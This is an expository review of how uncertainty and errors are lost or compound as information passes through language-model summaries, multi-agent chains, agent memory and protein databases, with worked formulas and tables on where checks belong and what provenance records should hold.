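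Newer models may also interpret general claims too broadly. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) compared how scientists, laypeople and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpreted generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated the claims as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. In a pipeline, one model could therefore turn a limited finding into a generic, and the next could apply it more widely than most scientists would.

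Source texts may express less doubt than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models became common writing tools. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" hardly changed. The decline is consistent with models removing hedges as they help researchers write, but the comparison does not show that models caused it. If an abstract has lost its hedges, even an accurate summary could express more confidence than the researchers had.

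### Hedges in clinical text

A hedge in a medical record can determine a patient's care, since possible pneumonia may call for another scan and definite pneumonia for treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) used 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 phrases that state how certain a finding is, such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of". Three cheaper models from 2025 summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

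Given an ordinary instruction, the models kept 33% to 55% of the findings. Of the findings they kept, they preserved the level of certainty in 34% to 46% and turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. They made a finding sound less certain in only 1% to 2% of cases. Plain-language versions for patients were worse than summaries for clinicians, and patients are less able to check a confident statement.

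A second instruction was for the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table shows its effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries, with figures calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Out of 100 findings in the original | Ordinary instruction | Told to keep uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Appear in the summary | 50 | 62 |
| Appear with the same certainty | 23 | 39 |
| Appear as definite statements | 19 | 15 |

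The instruction helped, unlike the general request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, perhaps because it named the mistake to avoid. But it also led the model to include more findings, so the number of wrongly definite statements fell only from 19 to 15.

These figures are rough. About 35% of the phrases were firm denials, such as "no pneumonia", and the main results do not separate them from real hedges. The software that picked out the phrases was right about 82% of the time in a human check. The results look much worse than those of Liu and colleagues, whose models almost never made a planted diagnosis definite. But Liu and colleagues tracked a single, clearly hedged diagnosis in each record, which is probably easier to preserve than the many different phrases in a real document.

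The models lose hedges even though they can usually recognise them. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one phrase at a time and asked how certain it was, the model chose the right level out of five in 78% of cases. It had most trouble distinguishing "possible" from neighbouring levels such as "probable". A standard measure of text similarity gave about 82% in every condition, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the change in certainty.

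Informal hedges may be especially likely to be lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, while formal hedges held steady or became slightly more common. Patients mostly speak informally. If the same is true of English, a patient's "I think, but my mother was never sure" is less likely to survive than "possible allergy", although both are reasons for a doctor to check.

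### Passing text through several models

Researchers study repeated relaying with a version of the children's game of telephone, in which each model sees only the previous model's message. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) started with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They told each copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each chain had 100 relays, and they ran it 100 times.

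The researchers tracked 26 pieces of information in the article, and on average 8.8 (34%) remained at the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays, and the text was fairly stable after that. If every relay had lost the same share, about 21 pieces would have remained at that point. A pipeline with only a few relays may therefore lose a large part of what a much longer one would. Asking the last model to write for a human reader did not restore any of the lost information.

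Names, places and the project's cost tended to survive, while hedges disappeared quickly, along with supporting details such as percentages, quotations and the council's vote. Readers at the end of the chain would know that Riverside planned to renovate its libraries, but probably not that a councilman expected the budget to grow or that 27% of residents opposed the plan. The test is weak evidence about hedges in particular, because only 2 of the 26 pieces of information were hedges, and both came from politicians' remarks.

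In another of the paper's experiments, texts that began with different levels of confidence all moved towards a moderate level when relayed. Relaying can therefore make a very confident claim sound less certain, as well as making a tentative one sound more certain. This leaves the reader worse off, because a well-established result and a guess can end up sounding equally reliable. People who read the relayed versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and noticed less of the disagreement.

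How much doubt survives depends partly on the instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts", which encourages each model to cut. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which repeated an earlier telephone experiment with GPT-3.5, warns that telling models to be as accurate as possible can discourage cutting and make relaying look safer than it is. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated a text back and forth between languages. Errors built up along the chain, and adding languages or models often made them worse. A low temperature and a prompt that discouraged departures from the original reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

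People also lose information when they relay text, though not necessarily the same information. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) studied people who summarised one another's summaries of research papers. The outcomes and conclusions of the research were damaged most, and less important details often replaced them. Human relaying is therefore not a safe standard for judging models, and a person in the middle of a chain will not necessarily restore what a model dropped.

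### What an agent writes down for later

An agent also relays text to itself through memory software, which often condenses a conversation into short facts and supplies them in later sessions, when the agent can no longer see the conversation. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, with conversations that mentioned in passing that Alice was an administrator. Alice later lost that status and kept only viewer access. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to decide on requests that required different levels of access.

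When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the record and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the statement that Alice had become an administrator, with no sign that it might be out of date. Although nobody had tried to deceive the agent, it then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

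The test is small and artificial, and a real company should check a list of permissions rather than an agent's memory. But it shows that two problems can combine. The memory software removed the tentative wording, and the fact later became wrong. Storing the original words avoids the first problem. In a related test, a simpler memory system did this and kept the tentative wording, while both commercial products rewrote it every time.

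### Why the receiving agent's confidence misses the sender's doubt

When a message leaves out the doubt, a developer might hope to find it in the receiving model's confidence. For example, a user asks an *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents, when a bridge opened. The orchestrator passes the question to a *subagent*, which gives 1931 a probability of 60% and 1932 a probability of 40%, but replies only "1931".

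Developers commonly estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, or from how much its answers vary when it repeats the task. Once the orchestrator has received "1931", it will give that year a probability close to 100% and repeat it every time. Both measures then reflect how certain the orchestrator is about what to write after reading the reply, and provide almost no evidence about when the bridge opened.

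The loss can be put as an equation. *Entropy*, written H, measures how spread out the possible answers are. If the whole chain runs many times, the entropy of the final answer is

H(answer) = H(answer | reply) + I(answer; reply)

The first term on the right is the variation that remains once the subagent has replied. The second, the mutual information, is the variation that comes from which reply the subagent gave. If the subagent samples its reply from its probabilities, the total is 0.97 bits. The orchestrator copies whatever it receives, so the first term is 0 and all the uncertainty is in the second. Repeating only the orchestrator's step cannot reveal this uncertainty, so someone would have to run the subagent again or obtain its probabilities.

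*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether this happens in practice. In its experiments, a subagent answered a question and an orchestrator relayed the reply. The researchers tested three models with downloadable weights and applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents. The tasks involved recalling facts, estimating quantities and using tools.

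The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, a problem the researchers call *vanishing uncertainty*. The correlation was weak even when they held the relayed content fixed, so changes to the content cannot explain it. A developer who monitored only the orchestrator would often miss that the subagent's answer was uncertain.

The experiment compared numerical measures, so it does not show what happens to a hedge in the reply. If the subagent writes "probably 1931", the orchestrator may pass on "probably", with the risks described above. If the orchestrator has its own information about the bridge, its confidence might also fall when it receives the wrong year. That would be a useful check, but it would not show how confident the subagent was.

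*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes that an output's uncertainty should include errors inherited from earlier agents. In the simplest case, with one input, the probability of a wrong answer is

P(wrong) = P(wrong | input right) × P(input right) + P(wrong | input wrong) × P(input wrong)

If the subagent's reply has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the orchestrator miscopies 1% of correct replies and never corrects a wrong one, the bridge answer has a 0.01 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4, or about 41%, chance of being wrong. Counting only the orchestrator's copying errors would give 1%. The method records which earlier outputs each agent used and calculates such a figure for every output during a single run, without repeating the whole chain. The calculation still depends on a realistic estimate of the subagent's uncertainty and on how often the orchestrator corrects mistakes.

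### When a score no longer refers to the same thing

Passing on the subagent's number would solve only part of the problem, because a later component may misunderstand what the number measures. Xia and colleagues use the term *uncertainty signal* for anything that a later component or person treats as evidence of uncertainty, such as a probability, a checker's score or a written warning. They argue that a signal has no fixed meaning on its own, and they record what the signal is about, what decision it informs, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it.

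Their example is again the office assistant, this time answering whether a contractor can have an exception to buy a laptop.

| Stage | Signal | What it is about | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model drafts an answer | Internal confidence | The draft | The model, while drafting |
| The software receives the draft | A score | The draft | The software, to decide whether to continue or ask a human |
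| The employee gets a reply | A warning that the rules on contractors look incomplete | Whether there is enough information to decide | The employee, to decide whether to wait for a review |
| Managers review many such cases | A record that these questions often need a human | Whether the assistant is suitable for such questions | Auditors, to set limits on its use |

This design preserves the uncertainty because the message changes when the claim it describes changes. A simpler design might pass the same number through every step. For example, the model might be 90% confident that its draft agrees with the rules the search found, and that figure might be well calibrated. The software then shows the employee "90% confident", and the employee takes this to mean a 90% chance that the purchase is allowed.

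The two probabilities can be very different. If the search had an even chance of finding the rule that applies to contractors, and the answer is right 90% of the time when it found the rule and 20% of the time when it did not, the chance that the answer is right is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. The 90% still correctly describes the draft's agreement with the rules, but the employee has applied it to a different question. A manager who averages such scores over a thousand answers could make the same mistake and report that the assistant is right 90% of the time.

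Xia and colleagues add that a score can be good enough for one purpose and unsuitable for another. If wrong drafts usually score lower than right ones, the software can use the scores to choose which drafts a human checks first, even if a score of 0.9 does not correspond to 90% accuracy. Showing the score to an employee as a percentage also requires calibration. Using it to decide when to stop and ask for help requires a cut-off that works reliably across cases.

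The survey offers a framework for describing these changes but does not measure how often a score is misread in real products. It does identify where a repair is possible. If the software discards a signal before the answer reaches the employee, managers cannot restore it in a later review.

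## Do errors grow along a chain of agents, and where should they be checked?

People often estimate the reliability of a chain of agents by multiplying the reliability of its steps. If each step is 95% reliable, ten steps in a row will succeed 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. This assumes that each step is equally likely to fail regardless of what happened before, that one mistake spoils the result, and that no later step corrects an earlier one. The last assumption is often wrong, because a later agent may notice that a total doesn't add up, or look the figure up again.

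### A model that allows for repair

Let p be the probability that the work is wrong after a given step. At the next step, the agent introduces an error into correct work with probability e, and repairs wrong work with probability r. The new probability of error is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)e

This levels off at e / (e + r), where repairs balance new errors. The table starts from correct work and uses e = 0.05.

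| Steps | No repair | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 20% |

Errors can also become less common along the chain. If the first agent's work is wrong 42% of the time, two more agents with e = 0.05 and r = 0.2 reduce that to 32%. Whether errors grow therefore depends on the first agent's error rate as well as on the later agents' e and r.

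The model's weak point is its assumption that r stays the same however long an error has been in the text. An agent might easily correct a wrong figure in a table but miss the same figure once another agent has based an argument on it.

### Errors that become harder to find

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether errors grow along a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a short narrative, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. After the researcher's step, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

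In one illustration, the researcher agent reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

Two detectors examined each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

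| Output examined | GPT-4o found | Program found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Part of this decline may be harmless, because a detector cannot find a wrong figure that an agent has left out. In a later experiment, about 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final report even without any checking.

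That later experiment used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. With the number-matching program at the end, 58.4% remained. With the same program at every handoff, passing corrections to the next agent, 16.2% remained.

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The experiment shows that correcting errors works, but it would have tested timing better if the end check had been able to send the report back. The program also had the correct values to compare against. A real system would have to find those values in the filings.

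In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure but did not replace it with the right one. The false alarm rate was one in 266.

### Why the escape probabilities do not multiply

Singh and Pawar also estimate survival by multiplying the probabilities that an error escapes each of the three checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This is lower than the 16.2% that survived in the same experiment, and less than half of the 23.7% that they report as undetected at the end of the chain. The 23.7% counts errors that both detectors missed in the final text of the first experiment, which had no corrections and ran on a different model, so it does not measure the quantity that the product predicts.

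The paper attributes the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding and number formats, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B", but its counts suggest a more general reason. The first check caught 261 errors, and the later two caught only 5 of the 85 it had missed. Multiplying would be valid if each check caught its stated share of the errors that remained, but a program that fails to match a number once will usually fail again. All three checks missed 80 errors (23.1%), and at least 24 of those then disappeared from the report without a correction.

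The counts also weaken the paper's claim that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff. The third check caught 10.7% of the original errors, but only 24.6% were still in the text by then. The three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the errors present at each stage. Errors did become harder to catch, but much less so than the escape probabilities suggest.

### A chain in which errors became less common

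Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that unsupported claims decreased along the chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis and black holes, and scored each answer for unsupported claims from 0 to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

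Repair was easier in their chains because each model saw the original question and every earlier answer, and the topics were ones that models know about from training. The agents in the financial chain could not recall a company's costs and had no filing to consult.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The later model corrected 35% of them, which would be a repair rate of about a third in the two-state model. It weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Another 11% disappeared, and 4% were correct claims that the later model distorted or needlessly removed. Some of the improvement therefore came from writing less, which helps explain why accuracy did not rise as well.

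The order of the models also explains part of the trend. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main test and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third, so the fall could reflect a difference between models. In a separate test that varied the order, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA wrote last, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so seeing earlier answers seemed to help it, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

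Retrieved documents helped accuracy more than extra agents did. A single model scored 0.792 on its own. With documents, it scored 0.798 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.815 in another. The three-model chain scored 0.769.

### The 17-fold amplification figure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. It reported that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents under an orchestrator by a factor of 4.4. Discussions of agent systems sometimes cite these figures.

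Kim, Gu and colleagues define these figures as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text the agents produced while working, not as ratios of error rates. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so failures could not increase 17-fold. They report that the ratio of multi-agent to single-agent failure rates is about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for agents under an orchestrator.

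The independent agents were not a chain either, because they worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification measure had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658).

The misreading is easy to make because the paper's introduction describes individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output". *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities, proves that it cannot exceed the number of agents, and then cites 17.2 and 4.4 as measured values of that ratio. The main experiments used at most four agents, so 17.2 would violate the theorem if it were such a ratio.

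The success rates are more useful. They compare a single agent with a team led by an orchestrator, given the same computing budget. On financial analysis, using the team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different parts of the question separately. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2%.

### Estimating inherited error

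A developer who cannot check every output needs to know which ones are most likely to contain an inherited error. *PropUQ-MAS* estimates this while the agents are running. For an output that uses several earlier ones, the risk R is

R = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − a₁R₁)(1 − a₂R₂)…

where u is the probability that the agent makes a mistake of its own, R₁ is the risk of the first earlier output, and a₁ is the probability that the agent accepts that output if it is wrong. The agent reports its own acceptance scores. In a simple chain with u = 0.05 and a = 0.8, the risk levels off at 20.8%, close to the 20% in the two-state model. The small difference arises because an agent that rejects a wrong input can still make a new mistake.

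In one of the paper's examples, four painters each work 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one worked. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four, and a third got it right. A summarising agent followed the first two and put its own risk of error at 10%. The earlier outputs had risks of 20%, 30% and 5%, and the summariser's acceptance scores were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The formula gives

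1 − 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 46.9%

which is a much better warning than 10%.

The acceptance scores do help predict whether an agent will repeat an error. When an earlier output was wrong, agents that reported the lowest acceptance repeated its error 5% of the time, while those that reported the highest repeated it 97% of the time. But the formula treats every additional input as another possible source of error. If three agents independently reached the same answer, each with a 10% risk of error, and the summariser fully accepted all three, the formula would give a risk of at least 27%, even though their agreement should lower the risk.

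Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to a related feature. In PropUQ-MAS, a riskier input can never make the output less risky if everything else stays the same. Their method, IE-Prop, learns two effects for each exchange, one for the case where the sender was right and one for the case where it was wrong. It averages them using the sender's estimated risk R₁, and adds the result to the log-odds b suggested by the receiver's own output:

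log-odds of error = b + (1 − R₁)d_right + R₁d_wrong

Suppose an agent overrules the answer it received, and its own output suggests a 20% risk of error. In this invented example, overruling a correct answer adds 2 to the log-odds of error and overruling a wrong one subtracts 1, with each change weighted by its probability. If the sender's risk was 10%, the agent's risk rises to 58%, because the agent has probably discarded a correct answer. If the sender's risk was 80%, the agent's risk falls to 14%. PropUQ-MAS would give 20% in both cases if the agent reported an acceptance of zero.

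IE-Prop is harder to use because it must be trained on examples with known correct answers, while PropUQ-MAS needs no training. IE-Prop also needs the receiver's output, so it cannot give a warning before the receiver has replied.

Ganguly and colleagues compared the two methods on maths and medical questions by how well they ranked wrong final answers above right ones. IE-Prop did better in 42 of 54 settings, but in the 18 settings that used the largest of the three models, each method did better in 9. That model had only 4 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about leading models. Both papers measured ranking rather than calibration, so a figure such as 46.9% may not match how often such answers are wrong.

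### When a second model is a poor check

A second model is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. The multiple-choice tests described earlier give reason to doubt that it will, especially when the two models are closely related. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that one pair of related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* explains that such shared errors often come from wrong options that look attractive, and a second model is likely to choose them too.

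Singh and Pawar's data show the same problem in models acting as checkers. They asked several models to find the 346 altered figures in the researcher agent's output, again without sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 23 in common, but they had 45. DeepSeek missed 47% of the errors Gemini missed, compared with 24% of all errors. Qwen3.5, the best of the group, missed 13% overall and 32% of those Gemini missed.

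The models tended to miss the same kind of error because they had the same information. They caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, which often looked absurd, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a cost that is 15% too high looks normal without the filing.

Adding a different kind of check helped more. On the researcher agent's output, GPT-4o missed 28% of the errors and the number-matching program missed 8%. Together they missed 2.3%, which is the rate expected if their misses were independent.

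In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in meaning shared almost as many errors as the most similar pairs (0.139 versus 0.141, where 0 is chance).

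A better measure was how much space a file-compression program saves by compressing two models' texts together, which reveals shared patterns of wording and order. The score for shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship was modest, and even a well-chosen pair may share some errors.

A model can sometimes identify its own false claim when it sees the claim without its earlier answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues) studied questions on which models often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When each model was asked separately about its own false claims, GPT-3.5 identified 67% as false, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94%. These are old models and the questions were chosen to produce this failure, but the result suggests keeping the earlier answer out of the checker's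 prompt.

### Where to spend one check

If a check works equally well at every step and can correct the errors it finds, it belongs at the end of the chain. In the ten-step chain with e = 0.05 and r = 0.2, a check that fixes 80% of errors lowers the final error rate from 19% to 4% if it runs after the last step. If it runs after the fifth step, the final error rate is 16%, because the remaining steps introduce new errors.

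An earlier check is justified if errors become harder to find later, if redoing later steps would take a lot of work, or if nobody can undo a later step, such as a payment. Singh and Pawar also recommend checking anything an agent is about to write to its long-term memory, since every later session may use it.

Suppose a developer can run only one check in the financial chain, and it corrects every error it catches. The number-matching program's results suggest that the check would catch 92% of errors from the step just completed, 73% from one step earlier and 65% from two steps earlier. The table shows how many of 16 wrong figures across 100 reports would remain under two invented patterns of error.

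| Position of the check | Researcher makes 13 errors, analyst 2, writer 1 | Researcher makes 8 errors, analyst 4, writer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 4.0 remain | 8.6 remain |
| After the analyst | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| After the writer | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The check should come right after the researcher if most errors start there, and after the writer if errors are spread more evenly. Moving it from the researcher's output to the analyst's catches 92% of the analyst's new errors but no longer catches 19% of the researcher's, so the move is worthwhile if the analyst makes more than about a fifth as many errors as the researcher. The true threshold may be lower, because some of the older errors that the program failed to find were probably no longer in the text.

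The developer therefore needs to know where errors enter the chain. One way to find out is to check a random sample of each agent's outputs against the filings by hand, counting only the errors that were not already in that agent's input.

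## What should a record of provenance contain, and which formats can carry it?

A developer who wants to check an agent's figures against company filings first has to know which filing each figure came from. A provenance record can store that link and, if the format allows it, any uncertainty that the figure alone doesn't show.

### A record for the face predicted from DNA

Each way of losing uncertainty suggests something worth recording. The table shows an example record for the face in the California case. The inputs, the artist's additions and the ban on face recognition are real, but the probabilities, test results, version number and identifiers are invented.

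| Field | Why a recipient needs it | Entry for the face |
|---|---|---|
| Status: observed, calculated or predicted | A predicted face and a photograph can share a file format | Predicted. An artist added the haircut and moustache |
| Model and version | An error rate applies to one version | Face model 4.2 |
| Inputs | The next step may need the original evidence | DNA from the crime scene; a witness's description of the moustache |
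| Alternatives and their probabilities | The likeliest value alone hides a near-tie | Eyes: brown 84%, intermediate 9%, blue 7%. Weight: no evidence, drawn at a default value |
| Meaning of the probabilities | A recipient may apply them to another question | They refer to single traits, not the whole face, and already allow for how common each colour is |
| Tests | Without them, nobody knows whether 84% means 84% | Eye colour: 400 volunteers. Whole face: no independent test |
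| Permitted uses | A use may need more accuracy than the item has | Public appeals. No face recognition |
| Link to the original | Someone has to be able to check | Sample 0417. No photograph exists, so compare a suspect's DNA |
| Identifiers | Copies can pass for separate evidence | Image F-23, from sample 0417 |

"Calculated" means somebody applied a fixed rule to observations, as when a nurse works out body mass index from height and weight. The entry about each colour's frequency prevents a downstream model from adjusting for that frequency a second time.

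The record needs two identifiers, an image number to detect copies and a sample number to detect different images made from the same DNA. If a detective finds the portrait on two websites, she can tell from the image number that both are the same picture. If the company draws a second, older face from the same DNA, that image gets a new number, but she can tell from the sample number that both faces depend on one piece of evidence. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, cannot do either job alone, because saving the image in another format changes the hash.

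A full record is often too long to send with every value, so a system can attach a short label and keep the rest in a database. The label should contain at least the status, the probability and the source identifier, because the recipient needs these if the link to the database breaks.

### Evidence codes for genes

Biologists have separated experimental results from predictions in this way for decades. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. Each *annotation*, a statement that a gene has a certain function, comes with a code for the kind of evidence behind it. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* lists more than a dozen, including these four.

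| Code | Evidence | Can a reader trace it to an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | A direct laboratory test of the gene's product | Yes, in the cited paper |
| IBA | An inference from related genes on an evolutionary tree | Yes, to the experiments on those relatives |
| ISS | Similarity to another gene's sequence or structure | Depends on the other gene's record |
| IEA | An automatic annotation that no person reviewed | Generally not |

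A program can use the codes to keep only the annotations that have laboratory evidence, which ordinary hedges don't allow. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) ignored words such as "predicted", "likely" and "hypothetical" in database entries because they had no precise definition and weren't used consistently.

The codes do give some indication of accuracy on average. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) added errors to a Gene Ontology database at known rates and measured how much the matches between similar sequences got worse. They used the results to estimate that 49% of the existing annotations based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the others. The estimate is indirect, and the database dates from March 2006.

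But a code is little help in judging how reliable a single annotation is. The wiki edition of the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* warns against using the codes as a measure of quality, because methods with the same code differ in reliability and researchers apply them with different amounts of care. An inference from a nearly identical gene, which usually has the same function, can be more reliable than a badly done laboratory test.

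### How wrong annotations spread

Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of known proteins, so databases copy most annotations from similar proteins. Those proteins' annotations may themselves have been copied. In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues modelled such chains mathematically and concluded that repeated copying steadily lowers a database's quality. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the theory to databases that supply annotations to one another in layers.

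A simpler version than theirs shows what an evidence code could prevent. Let W be the share of existing entries that are wrong, and c the probability that a copied annotation doesn't fit the new protein. If a program copies from a randomly chosen entry, the new entry is wrong with probability

W + (1 − W)c

Suppose copying an entry has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and a database starts with laboratory-tested entries, 2% of which are wrong. The database then grows a hundredfold, with one in 100 new entries tested and the rest copied. About 37% of its entries end up wrong. If the copying program uses evidence codes to copy only from tested entries, the figure is about 12%. The real benefit would be smaller, because the nearest tested protein is often a more distant relative, which makes copying errors more likely.

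Schnoes and colleagues measured error rates in database annotations for 37 families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They checked 7,255 entries against the features that experiments had shown an enzyme in each family must have. In three databases that relied largely on automatic methods, between about 5% and 63% of annotations were wrong, depending on the group of families. In Swiss-Prot, where experts review the entries, the rate was close to zero for most families.

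Almost none of the entries that scientists submitted to the largest of these databases in 1993 were wrong, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 were. Clusters of similar proteins with the same wrong annotation also appeared around single early mistakes. For example, one protein was labeled as an enzyme it almost certainly wasn't, and 11 very similar proteins had the same wrong label. Schnoes and colleagues inferred from this pattern that annotations had been copied, but could not prove it because the records did not include each annotation's source.

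About 85% of the errors were too specific rather than completely unfounded. For example, an entry named a particular reaction when the evidence showed only that the protein belonged to a broad group. A record that allowed "member of this group, reaction unknown" would have avoided many of these errors. The overall rates probably don't apply to all proteins, because the researchers chose groups that are hard to annotate, in which similar enzymes do different things.

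Later work suggests that the problem persisted beyond the 2005 data. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) tested 122 proteins from one enzyme class in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the entries in that class may be wrong. This is a single, poorly studied class, so the figure is better evidence of how high the error rate can get than of how high it usually is.

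Copying can occasionally be detected without a provenance record. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (2015) found 99 protein entries with the misspelling "Putaitve", which automatic tools had evidently copied. Wrong annotations that are spelled correctly can't be traced this way. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) report in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* that databases often don't document the source of a copied annotation and lack confidence estimates for most annotations. In the archives that hold the original submissions, only the submitter can correct an entry. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 wrong entries and found that 107 had not changed.

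A probability does not help if it rests on a wrong source that nobody can see. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a program that put a protein in the wrong enzyme class with a probability of 1, because the protein closely resembled another whose database entry was wrong. The researchers could trace the error only because they knew which entry the program had relied on. They read the paper cited in that entry, found the mistake and corrected it, and the program then gave the right class.

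The record should also cover training data. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025) checked 453 functions that an AI model had predicted for proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. In 121 cases, the prediction matched the current entry in UniProt, a major protein database, but 87% of those entries were already in the version of UniProt that supplied the model's training data. A reader who didn't know this would mistake a repeated annotation for independent confirmation.

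### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, reports its uncertainty as a score from 0 to 100, called *pLDDT*, for each amino acid, the unit from which proteins are built. The score is AlphaFold's estimate of how closely the local shape matches the true structure. Closeness is the percentage of distances between nearby atoms that are right to within a set tolerance, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A score of 90 therefore means that AlphaFold predicts about 90% of these checks would succeed, not that the shape has a 90% probability of being right.

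The traditional file format for protein structures has no column for such a score, so AlphaFold's files put it in the column for the *B-factor*. In a structure from X-ray experiments, the B-factor describes how blurred an atom's position is. If u is the atom's typical displacement in any one direction, then

u = √(B / 8π²)

High B-factors mean poorly located atoms, but high pLDDT scores mean reliable predictions, so anyone who confuses the two will read the file backwards.

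| Number in the column | Correct reading, as pLDDT | Wrong reading, as a B-factor |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Very high confidence | Displacement of 1.1 Å: a blurred atom |
| 30 | Very low confidence, perhaps no fixed shape | Displacement of 0.6 Å: a fairly well located atom |

A program that gives less weight to atoms with high B-factors would rely least on the best parts of the prediction and most on the worst. The format preserves the number exactly but has no way to record what it measures.

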